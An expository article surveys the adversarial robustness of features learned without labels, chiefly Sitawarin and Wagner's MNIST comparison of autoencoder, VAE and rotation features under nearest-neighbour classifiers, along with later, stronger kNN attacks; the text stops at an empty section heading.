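# Adversarial robustness of features learned without labels: autoencoders, variational autoencoders and rotation prediction

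## Learning features without labels, and testing them against attack

In a neural network that classifies images, the early and middle layers, called the encoder, turn the pixels into a vector of numbers, and the last layer predicts a class from that vector. The vector is called the image's representation, or its features. In supervised learning, people label every training image by hand, and training adjusts the encoder and the last layer together until the predictions match the labels. Unsupervised and self-supervised methods train the encoder without these labels, on a task whose answers come from the image itself.

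A change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Experiments can test whether features learned without labels are harder to disturb in this way than features learned with labels, but the results depend a good deal on how the experimenter runs the test.

### Three ways to learn without labels

Researchers ran many of the early experiments on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. One of these images, a 4, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, so a network receives it as a list $x$ of 784 numbers. MNIST labels the image as a 4, but none of the three methods below uses that label.

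An autoencoder consists of two networks back to back. The encoder $f$ maps the 784 numbers to a much shorter list, the latent code, and the decoder $g$ maps the code back to 784 pixels. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the training images:

$$\|g(f(x)) - x\|_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{784} \big(g(f(x))_i - x_i\big)^2$$

If the code were as long as the image, the network could copy its input and learn nothing. A short code forces the encoder to produce a compact description, which for the 4 might include its slant, the thickness of the stroke and the width of the gap at the top. Every pixel counts equally in the error. Closing the gap would turn the 4 into a 9 but change only a few pixels, so a difference that determines the class adds very little to the error.

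Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replaced the fixed code with a probability distribution over codes, which gives the variational autoencoder (VAE). For the 4, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code. Together these define a Gaussian distribution $q(z|x)$. The decoder defines $p(x|z)$, the probability of an image given a code, and a standard Gaussian $p(z)$ serves as the prior, the distribution of codes before anyone has seen an image. Ideally training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model gives to the 4. Computing it would mean integrating over every possible code, so Kingma and Welling maximise a quantity that never exceeds it, the evidence lower bound:

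$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. $\log p(x)$ minus the bound is also a KL divergence, between $q(z|x)$ and the true distribution of codes for this image, so the bound holds.

The first term is the reconstruction term. The encoder supplies a code, the decoder turns it into a probability of ink at each pixel, and the term is high when those probabilities fit the actual 4. The second term penalises codes that stray from the prior, and for Gaussians it has a closed form:

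$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big)$$

The KL term is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, which means the code carries no information about the image. Reconstruction favours narrow, well-separated distributions for different digits, while the KL term favours one broad distribution for all of them.

The code that reaches the decoder is a random draw, $z = \mu + \sigma \odot \xi$, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Writing the draw this way confines the randomness to ξ, so the gradient can pass through μ and σ into the encoder's weights. In their experiments, one draw per image was enough with batches of 100. Because the draw differs each time, the decoder has to rebuild the 4 from a range of nearby codes.

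Rotation prediction needs no decoder. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, turned each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a network to tell the four versions apart. If $F_k$ is the probability that the network gives to the $k$-th rotation, the loss for one image is

$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3} \log F_k\big(\mathrm{rot}(x, 90k^\circ)\big)$$

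Rotation prediction relies on the idea that recognising a 4 on its side requires some notion of how a 4 normally stands. (A round 0 gives much less to go on.) Flips and transpositions produce quarter turns exactly, so they leave no resampling traces that would reveal the rotation. The choice of layer from which features are taken can matter as much as the choice of method. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a classifier reached 89.06% accuracy on features from the second of the network's four blocks but 61.73% on features from the fourth, presumably because the last layers specialise in rotation.

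### Attacks, budgets and defences

An adversarial perturbation of the 4 is a list δ of 784 small changes. Let $L$ be the classifier's loss, which is high when the prediction is wrong, and let $y$ be the correct class. The attacker looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

and keeps every pixel of $x+\delta$ between 0 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Under the ℓ2 norm it limits the overall length of δ, the square root of the summed squares. Under the ℓ∞ norm it limits the largest change to any single pixel. An ℓ2 budget of 2 pays for turning four pixels from fully white to fully black, or for shifting all 784 by about 0.07. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 lets every pixel move by a quarter of the range, and the total ℓ2 length can then reach 7. Numbers under the two norms are not interchangeable, and neither norm matches human perception exactly,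 as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledged.

Experimenters report robustness in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, within a stated limit on perturbation size. The other measure is the mean ℓ2 norm of the smallest perturbations found that change each image's class. Both measures overstate robustness when the attack is weak, because an attack can show that a perturbation of some size changes the class but can't rule out a smaller one that also does.

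The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

They use simple arithmetic to explain why such a crude step works. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$. Moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits.

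Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind, moving the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

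The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation δ that causes a misclassification. Its ℓ2 form minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x+\delta)$, where $h$ stays high until a wrong class has the highest score, and repeats the search for different values of $c$. It was first used against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% of images.

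Adversarial training is the defence against which researchers usually measure others. It places the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each batch, the training program runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights θ on the perturbed images. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported over 89% robust accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks in their tests. The method does not depend on class labels, because $L$ can also be the rotation loss or the reconstruction error. An encoder can therefore be trained adversarially with or without labels, and a comparison of encoders has to treat the two conditions separately.

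Some defences only make gradients less useful to the attacker, which is called gradient masking. Adversarial perturbations still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them. Networks trained on FGSM examples are a standard case. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that these networks resist attacks that use their own gradients better than attacks made without access to the network, even though an attacker with more information should do at least as well.

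### Giving the encoder a class to lose

All these attacks are designed to change the class a model predicts, but an autoencoder outputs pixels and a rotation network outputs a rotation. The experimenter therefore has to add a classifier, and there are several ways to do this.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, froze the trained network and stored the features of every training image. A new image then took the majority label of its 75 nearest neighbours in feature space, by Euclidean distance. This is a kNN classifier. A vote offers no smooth gradient, so their attack works on the features. It picks a nearby group of $m$ training images $x_i$ from another class and solves

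$$\min_\delta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \|f(x_i) - f(x+\delta)\|_2^2 \quad \text{with } \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

In the running example, the attack moves the features of the 4 towards a cluster of 9s. The attack is a heuristic, because finding the best attack on a kNN classifier is intractable for large $k$, so the perturbations it finds may well be larger than necessary.

Sitawarin and Wagner found gradient masking in one of their own MNIST networks, which they had trained adversarially under the ℓ∞ norm. The network looked very robust to the gradient attack, but a boundary attack, which uses only the predicted labels and no gradients, found much smaller perturbations, with a mean length of about 2.0 on the first hundred test images. On their autoencoder, the gradient attack was stronger than the boundary attack, so this kind of masking probably does not explain that model's results.

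A linear probe is a linear classifier trained with labels on top of a frozen encoder. The encoder and probe are both differentiable, so PGD can be applied directly to the combined model. *Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) trains the probe on clean images only, then uses PGD to attack the encoder and probe together within an ℓ∞ bound. Since the probe has had no adversarial training, any robustness should come mostly from the encoder.

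A robustness test must use adversarial images crafted against the encoder being tested. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, crafted adversarial images against encoders from four training methods, each with a linear probe, and tested them on the others. The images transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Withstanding images crafted against a supervised network is therefore very weak evidence that an autoencoder is robust.

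A third option is fine-tuning, in which the experimenter continues training the whole encoder with labels and then attacks the result. This usually improves accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Gidaris and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of their best rotation-based classifier from 91.16% to 92.17%, compared with 92.80% for the same architecture trained with labels throughout. But the labels also change the encoder, so the attack tests what remains of the features learned without them.

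An attack can also target features directly, without a classifier. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated photographs and perturbed the first until its features nearly matched those of the second. With ordinary supervised networks this was easy, and the perturbed photograph still looked like the original. With adversarially trained networks, they could not get close to the target features without moving far from the starting image. The test suits label-free encoders, but its distances depend on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature doubles every distance without changing a kNN classifier's answers. Engstrom and colleagues divided the distance by the length of the target's feature vector, probably for this or a similar reason.

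These settings can rank the same encoders differently. A linear probe uses only a few directions in feature space, so an attack can succeed by moving the features along those directions, even if they move little overall. A kNN vote depends on total distance to the stored examples, and the directions in which the features vary widely contribute most to that distance, even if they are unrelated to the class. Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself. Sitawarin and Wagner's figures show a reversal between two supervised MNIST networks, a plain one and one trained with manifold mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and their labels. With their own final layers, the plain network was more robust, with a mean ℓ2 perturbation norm of 1.47 against 0.97. With kNN on a middle layer, the mixup network was more robust, at 2.23 against 2.11. The attack also changed, from Carlini-Wagner to the feature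 attack, so the figures don't show how much of the reversal came from the classifier and how much from the attack.

Every robustness figure should be reported with clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed images, because an encoder that maps all images to the same vector is perfectly stable but useless. Less extreme trade-offs between accuracy and robustness are common. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the mean ℓ2 perturbation norm for Sitawarin and Wagner's network from 0.21 to 1.24 but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.99% to 80.45%. The choice of images to average over also matters. An image that the model already misclassifies needs a perturbation of length zero, so a mean norm over the whole test set mixes ordinary mistakes with fragility, while a mean over only the correctly classified images leaves those mistakes out.

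### Two opposed expectations

Sitawarin and Wagner conjecture that features learned without labels are more robust because they are more redundant. A supervised encoder needs to keep only the information that separates the classes, whereas a model that must reconstruct its input has to keep much more. An attack that alters some parts of the image would leave the rest of that information intact. A second argument for expecting robustness concerns the cues that training with labels favors.

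Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) defined those cues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is any function $f$ from an image to a number. It is useful if it correlates with the class, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$, and robust if some correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation, $\mathbb{E}[\inf_\delta y f(x+\delta)] \ge \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. To show that such features exist in real data, they slightly perturbed CIFAR-10 images so that a standard classifier assigned each to a target class, then relabelled the images with that target. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but networks trained on them still reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images when the targets were random, and 43.7% when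 the target followed a fixed rule from the true class, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. The perturbations must therefore have carried patterns that predict the class. If supervised training picks up such patterns because they help with labels, training without labels gives an encoder less incentive to depend on them.

Li and colleagues found some support for this. They built training sets that held only the non-robust features of a supervised network, and trained new encoders on them with different methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced set of photographs in 200 classes, supervised training retained 64.5% of the accuracy it reached on natural images. Contrastive learning, which teaches an encoder to give similar features to altered copies of one image, retained 7.4%, and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, retained 14.1%. So the non-robust features of supervised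 networks are largely useful only to supervised learning. But the label-free methods had non-robust features of their own, which transferred just as badly. Removing non-robust features from the data did not make any of the methods robust either. On a version of CIFAR-10 that was meant to contain only robust features, the weakest of the four training methods kept 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

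Features of the data may also explain only part of a network's vulnerability. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) identified what they call adversarial bugs, perturbations that exploit a weakness in one set of weights and mostly fail on copies of the network trained from different random starting points. When they applied the ordinary training augmentations (small crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts) to perturbations chosen not to transfer, about 86% of the images returned to their correct class, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong class about 95% of the time. A different training task might change which cues an encoder uses, but there is no obvious reason it would remove weaknesses of this sort.

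The opposite expectation rests on the formulas themselves. The reconstruction error, the evidence lower bound and the rotation loss all take clean images as input, and none contains a term for $x + \delta$. An autoencoder can reach a low error while its code swings widely in response to changes that never occur in the training data. It also has to keep fine detail in order to rebuild the image, and each detail it keeps is something an attacker can alter. The small gap in the 4 shows how the redundancy argument might fail: if reconstruction hardly distinguishes a 4 from a 9, their codes may sit close together, and a short push is enough. In a VAE the noise enters after the encoder. It makes the decoder tolerant of small shifts in the code, but it does not limit how far μ moves when the pixels change. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) supplies the missing piece explicitly,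 with an extra penalty

$$\beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,q(z|x')\big)$$

where $x'$ ranges over the allowed perturbations of $x$ and β sets the weight of the penalty. PGD can find the worst $x'$ without any label. If the plain objective already produced stable codes, the penalty would have little to do.

The redundancy argument is weakest for rotation prediction, because a rotation network is a four-class classifier and doesn't reconstruct its input. Its training rewards any cue that reveals the orientation, whether or not the cue is robust.

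In an early experiment that went against the hopeful view, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that learns the distribution of the images and can classify digits without a separate classifier. Its error on clean MNIST images was 0.88%, but its error on adversarial examples at ε = 0.25 was 97.5%, worse than the 89.4% of their ordinary network. They concluded that being generative was not enough by itself to make a model robust, but left open whether another form of generative training might do better.

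## Seven networks compared on MNIST with a nearest-neighbour classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues tested only one kind of generative model. In 2019 Sitawarin and Wagner compared an autoencoder, a VAE and a rotation network with four supervised networks on MNIST, using the same architecture, nearest-neighbour classifier and basic attack for all seven. The autoencoder was much more robust than the other six, but a classifier that compared raw pixels without a network was slightly more robust still. A year later they published a much stronger attack but did not test the autoencoder against it.

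### The networks and the attack

All seven networks have three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, but they are trained on different tasks. The basic network learns the ten digit classes with an ordinary classification loss. Another supervised network adds the soft nearest neighbour loss, which in this experiment rewards features that keep the classes apart. The input mixup network trains on blends of two images with blended labels, and the manifold mixup network also blends the features inside the network. The autoencoder, the VAE and the rotation network use their usual objectives, which need no labels.

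Sitawarin and Wagner ran the kNN classifier with $k = 75$ on features from the third convolutional layer, because that layer balanced clean accuracy and robustness well. For the soft nearest neighbour loss and the mixup methods, they tried several settings and reported the most robust one with comparable accuracy. If this tuning biased the comparison, it probably favoured the supervised networks.

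The attack is their feature attack, with $m$ training digits $x_i$ from another class as the target. To find a short perturbation, and not just any perturbation within a budget, they put a price on length:

$$\min_\delta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \|f(x_i) - f(x+\delta)\|_2^2 + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

A high $c$ keeps δ short but may leave the class unchanged, while a low $c$ lets the features change more. A ten-step binary search looks for the $c$ that gives the shortest successful perturbation, with up to 500 gradient steps for each $c$ and $m = 100$. To get close to a 100% success rate on the autoencoder, Sitawarin and Wagner raised the limit to 1,000 gradient steps and started from a $c$ a hundred times larger.

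### The autoencoder's lead, and the raw pixels

The table gives the kNN results for each set of features. The last three columns show the share of all test digits that the classifier still labelled correctly at three ℓ2 budgets.

| Features | Labels used in training the features | Clean accuracy | Mean ℓ2 norm | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | no training | 94.6% | 3.14 | 89.1% | 76.8% | 55.8% |
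| Basic network | yes | 98.7% | 2.11 | 91.0% | 50.1% | 11.4% |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | yes | 99.4% | 1.71 | 85.6% | 26.6% | 5.5% |
| Input mixup | yes | 98.1% | 2.07 | 81.3% | 50.1% | 17.3% |
| Manifold mixup | yes | 98.4% | 2.23 | 90.2% | 52.7% | 17.9% |
| Autoencoder | no | 95.1% | 3.07 | 88.6% | 74.5% | 53.4% |
| VAE | no | 96.8% | 2.09 | 82.0% | 48.8% | 16.7% |
| Rotation | no | 91.3% | 2.22 | 75.3% | 48.3% | 19.9% |

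On average, the attack needed perturbations 46% longer against the autoencoder than against the basic network. Neither of the other label-free networks had a comparable advantage. The VAE was level with the basic network, and the rotation network fell between the basic network and manifold mixup.

The autoencoder led only at the larger budgets. At a budget of 1, the basic network still classified more digits correctly, mainly because it started from a higher clean accuracy. Perturbations of length 2 or 3 are not always subtle on MNIST. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019), by the same authors, introduced an earlier version of the attack and reported that some ℓ2 perturbations partly erased the line that separates a 6 from a 5, which made the digit somewhat ambiguous to a person as well. Part of the autoencoder's advantage is therefore at budgets where the correct label starts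 to become doubtful.

The VAE and the rotation network both did clearly worse than the basic network at a budget of 1 but better at 3. Mistakes on unperturbed digits also lower the rotation network's mean. If those digits were counted as length zero, its mean over the correctly classified digits would be about 2.43, compared with 2.26 for manifold mixup and 2.13 for the basic network. Sitawarin and Wagner report no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of this size are weak evidence either way.

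The result for raw pixels makes the autoencoder's less impressive. Compared with the pixels, the autoencoder's features gained half a point of clean accuracy but lost between 0.5 and 2.4 points at each budget. A layer that simply copied its input would score exactly as the pixels do, and the autoencoder's third layer may be close to that, since reconstruction trains the early layers to pass on whatever the decoder can use. The Jacobian norm is consistent with this. A very small change to the pixels grows by a factor of at most 1.47, on average, between the input and this layer, compared with 26.24 in the basic network.

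This fits the redundancy argument, but it fits a more ordinary explanation equally well. It may be that distances between raw digits are hard to attack, and that supervised training distorts those distances while reconstruction mostly preserves them.

kNN on pixels should be fairly robust, even without learned features. With $k = 1$, the classifier divides the space of images into Voronoi cells, one for each training image, containing the points closer to that image than to any other training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, proved that nearest-neighbour classifiers are robust if the training examples cover the data densely enough. Real images occupy only a thin region of the space, and the cells extend outwards from it in the directions that adversarial perturbations are thought to exploit.

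### A rotation network that did too well

The rotation network predicted the correct rotation for 99.29% of test images. That is surprisingly high, because a 1 or an 8 looks much the same upside down, and an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. About a fifth of MNIST images are 1s or 8s, so a network that had to guess whether each of these was upright or upside down would be right on at most about 90% of all images.

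Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that the rotation-prediction network relied on subtle clues, which they did not identify, and they suggest that its features may be trivial and non-robust. Some of the clues may be legitimate, since many people draw the upper loop of an 8 smaller than the lower one. But kNN has a clean accuracy of only 91.3% on these features, lower than on raw pixels, which suggests that much of what the network learned has little to do with which digit is in the image.

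### Adversarial training without labels

Sitawarin and Wagner also trained three of the networks adversarially under the ℓ2 norm, and the results give some support to the suspicion about trivial clues. Each network kept its original objective, so only the basic network used labels.

With a kNN classifier on top, the basic network, the autoencoder and the rotation network performed almost equally well. Their mean perturbation norms were 3.04, 3.02 and 3.00, and their clean accuracies were 97.3%, 96.4% and 97.2%, respectively. The rotation network improved the most, gaining almost six points of clean accuracy as well as a larger mean norm. The autoencoder's mean norm hardly changed, but its accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1 rose from 88.6% to 93.2%.

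The gains in clean accuracy surprised the researchers, because adversarial training with labels usually lowers it. They suggest that features which survive an attack are more likely to be common to all digits of a class, so the classes form tighter clusters and the nearest-neighbour vote improves. They did not test this explanation directly, but it is plausible, especially for the rotation network, which could no longer rely on clues that a small perturbation can remove.

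For the basic network and the autoencoder, Sitawarin and Wagner used a training attack with 40 steps of size 0.1, which can move an input a distance of up to 4. For the rotation network they used 20 steps of size 0.05, which can move it at most 1. This difference may explain why the rotation network was more accurate than the basic network at a budget of 1 (96.6% against 93.9%) but less accurate at a budget of 3 (45.7% against 51.0%).

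With this classifier and attack, the choice of objective made little difference to robustness once training included perturbed images. Training on these images improved robustness even without labels, but leaving out the labels did not increase the improvement.

### Does the bottleneck matter?

Both the autoencoder and the VAE compress the image into a small code, but only the autoencoder was robust. Sitawarin and Wagner inferred from this that the bottleneck is unlikely to play an important role in robustness, though the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion.

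Besides the bottleneck, the VAE differs from the autoencoder in having noise in the code, a KL term and a different output loss. Suppose a pixel is fully white, with value 1, and the decoder outputs $p$, between 0 and 1. The autoencoder's loss for that pixel is $(1-p)^2$, which never exceeds 1. The VAE treats the pixel as a yes-or-no variable with probability $p$, so its loss is $-\log p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. Any of these differences might have made the VAE's features easier to attack and hidden a benefit from the bottleneck. The comparison shows that a bottleneck does not guarantee robustness, but it could still contribute.

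The experiment also did not test features from the bottleneck. It used features from the third convolutional layer, which comes before the bottleneck in another autoencoder that Sitawarin and Wagner built with the same architecture. A narrow code can affect earlier layers through the gradients during training, but the classifier never used the code. A proper test would do two things that Sitawarin and Wagner did not: compare autoencoders that differ only in the width of the code, with the code as the classifier's input, and remove the VAE's noise and KL term one at a time.

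### Colour photographs

Sitawarin and Wagner also tried unsupervised models on CIFAR-10, but kNN accuracy on most of the features was "too low to consider", and they give no figures. They suggest that on datasets larger than MNIST the features may need supervised training or fine-tuning. Their published CIFAR-10 results cover only a supervised 20-layer network and its adversarially trained version. Replacing the final layer with kNN lowered the mean ℓ2 norm of adversarial perturbations from 0.21 to 0.14 for the ordinary network but raised it from 1.24 to 2.30 for the adversarially trained one.

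kNN, rather than the features, probably caused part of the failure. Gidaris and colleagues trained a classifier on rotation features that did well on CIFAR-10, so the features contained information about the class. But kNN with Euclidean distance cannot learn which directions to ignore, and in photographs, background and lighting may well affect the distance more than the difference between a cat and a dog does.

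In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) successfully applied kNN to photographs using a different label-free method, AMDIM. It trains an encoder so that the features of one altered view of an image carry as much information as possible about those of another. They kept $k = 75$ and essentially the same attack, and trained a supervised version of the encoder for comparison. They averaged their results over 1,000 images that each model classified correctly.

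On CIFAR-10, perturbations needed a mean ℓ2 norm of 0.667 to fool the label-free encoder, compared with 0.378 for the supervised version, although the label-free encoder had lower clean accuracy (84.6% compared with 92.0%). Under a gradient attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, it still classified 51.9% of the images correctly, compared with 18.7% for the supervised version. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the label-free encoder both required larger perturbations (a mean norm of 1.591 compared with 0.970) and had higher clean accuracy (86.1% compared with 75.4%).

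The STL-10 result reflects extra training data as well as the absence of labels. The dataset contains 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones, and only the label-free encoder could use the latter. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less confounded, but there too the two versions had different learning rates and training lengths. AMDIM also trains the encoder to keep its features informative when the image changes, whereas reconstruction and rotation prediction do not, so these results are weak evidence about autoencoders. The ℓ∞ attack took only 10 steps at the smaller budget, and the ℓ2 figures are subject to the weaknesses of the attack that Sitawarin and Wagner used on MNIST.

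### Why the first attacks were weak

For $k = 1$, the smallest adversarial perturbation is the shortest vector from the image to a Voronoi cell of another class. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) computes it from the distances to those cells.

For larger $k$, there is one cell for each possible set of $k$ neighbours. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019), by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, describes each cell as a convex polyhedron with at most $k(n-k)$ walls, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The label is constant inside a cell, so in principle an attacker could find the nearest point in every wrongly labelled cell and choose the closest of these. With 60,000 training digits and $k = 75$, there are about $10^{249}$ possible sets of neighbours, and each cell can have up to about 4.5 million walls. Attackers can't check that many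 cells, so they have to use heuristic searches.

The heuristic of 2019 aims at a poor target. Let $z$ be the features of the perturbed image and $\bar f$ the average of the features $f(x_i)$ in the chosen group. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \|f(x_i) - z\|_2^2 = m\,\|z - \bar f\|_2^2 + \text{constant}$$

The attack therefore always moves the image towards the centre of the group. But the vote changes as soon as the image crosses into a cell with a different label, and the nearest such cell may lie in another direction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) made a similar objection in *AdvKNN*. They trained a small network to estimate the proportions of each class among an image's neighbours, and used its gradients to guide their attack. They attacked deep kNN, a classifier that adds up the votes from every layer of a network. On MNIST they cut its accuracy to 5.71% with a mean ℓ2 perturbation norm of 1.49,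 while the first attack by Sitawarin and Wagner had left 17.44% with a norm of 3.48.

The measured robustness of kNN depended heavily on the attack, even on raw pixels with no network involved. With $k = 75$, the attack in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* needed a mean perturbation norm of 6.57 and still failed on some digits. The version used to compare the seven networks needed only 3.14 against nearly the same classifier.

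### The attack of 2020

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, rebuilt the attack around the vote itself. For kNN on pixels it solves

$$\min_\delta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big\{w_i\big(\|x_i - (x+\delta)\|_2^2 - \eta^2\big) + \Delta,\ 0\big\} + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

Here η is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, so a training example gets a vote only if it lies closer than η. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for examples of a wrong class and −1 for examples of the correct class, and Δ is a tiny constant that prevents ties. A wrong-class example adds to the sum until it is close enough to vote, and a correct-class example adds to it until it is too far away to vote. After that its term is zero, so the attack does not enlarge the perturbation to change that distance further. For a classifier on network features, the distances are between the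 images' features instead of the images themselves.

The image's neighbours change as it moves, so the new attack recomputes η and the chosen examples at regular intervals, while the old one fixed them at the start. The new attack also runs several times, first from the image itself and then from nearby training images of other classes, which helps when a search gets stuck.

Sitawarin and Wagner could check the new attack against the true minimum only on a small problem, telling 3s from 5s with 2,000 training digits and $k = 1$. The exact method of Yang and colleagues found a mean norm of 2.48 in about 30 hours. The new attack found 2.75 in five minutes, overstating robustness by 11%, and the old attack found 3.43, overstating it by 39%.

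The next attacks targeted several classifiers trained on the full MNIST set, using 100 correctly classified test digits for each. Single-layer kNN uses the features of the last convolutional layer, as in the comparison of seven networks, but with $k = 5$. The pooled version, based on work by Dubey and colleagues, compresses the features of all three convolutional layers into 64 numbers and uses these to find neighbours.

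| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean ℓ2 norm, old attack | Mean ℓ2 norm, 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN on raw pixels, $k = 5$ | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Single-layer kNN | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Single-layer kNN, adversarially trained network | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Deep kNN | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Deep kNN, adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Pooled features | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
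| Pooled features, adversarially trained network | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean perturbation norm of 2.83 to fool the adversarially trained network with its own final layer, more than the attacks on any of the kNN classifiers needed. In 2019, kNN had seemed to add robustness to adversarial training, but this advantage disappeared under the better attack. The comparison uses different attacks for different classifiers, so a stronger attack on the final layer might narrow the gap. Sitawarin and Wagner now consider their 2019 robustness figures inaccurate and see no significant improvement from kNN over adversarial training, except possibly in clean accuracy.

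### Later attacks, and the missing retest

Others have continued to improve attacks on kNN. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, compute how similar the perturbed image is to its closest training examples in each class. With $S_y$ for the similarity to the correct class $y$ and $S_j$ for the similarity to another class $j$, their attack maximises

$$-\log \frac{S_y}{S_y + \sum_{j \ne y} S_j}$$

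This is the usual classification loss with similarities in place of a network's class scores, so standard gradient attacks apply, and the attacker doesn't have to choose a target class in advance. Wang and colleagues used it to attack supervised networks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, where it reduced accuracy by at least 13% more than the first Sitawarin-Wagner attack and AdvKNN did.

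Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues later introduced a geometric attack in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2021). The attack starts in the Voronoi cell that contains the image, lists the cell's walls by distance, crosses the nearest one, and repeats until it reaches a cell with the wrong label. Given unlimited time, it finds the smallest perturbation. A faster approximate version considers only nearby training examples when it looks for neighbouring cells.

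Across seven small datasets, the approximate version found perturbations that were on average 11%, 8% and 4% shorter than those of the best earlier attack, for $k$ = 3, 5 and 7 respectively. Only one of these datasets resembles MNIST, and it consists of small greyscale images of two classes of clothing. On that dataset, the approximate version beat the 2020 attack by 3% at $k = 3$ and did slightly worse at $k = 7$. The 2020 attack therefore seems close to the best available on such images, at least for small $k$. The geometric search is hard to apply to network features because the flat walls between cells in feature space correspond to curved surfaces in pixel space.

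Nobody appears to have retested the 2019 autoencoder, VAE or rotation features with any of these stronger attacks. The 2020 attack shortened the perturbations by between 8% and 37%, depending on the classifier, so the old scores can't all be scaled down by the same factor. Raw pixels are probably the best guide to the autoencoder, since the two scored so similarly in 2019. If the autoencoder's mean norm fell by a third, as the raw-pixel norm did, it would drop from 3.07 to about 2.0, which is above the 1.52 for single-layer kNN on supervised features but well below the 2.83 for adversarial training. The VAE and the rotation network were already about level with the supervised networks, so either could prove more or less robust than those networks under the stronger attacks.

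## What makes a representation hard to attack

Sitawarin and Wagner tried to explain the autoencoder's greater robustness by two properties of its features: how an image's neighbours are spread around it, and how far a small change to the pixels moves the features. The second comes closer to explaining robustness, but only when that movement is measured relative to the distance between the classes.

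### Neighbours and stretching

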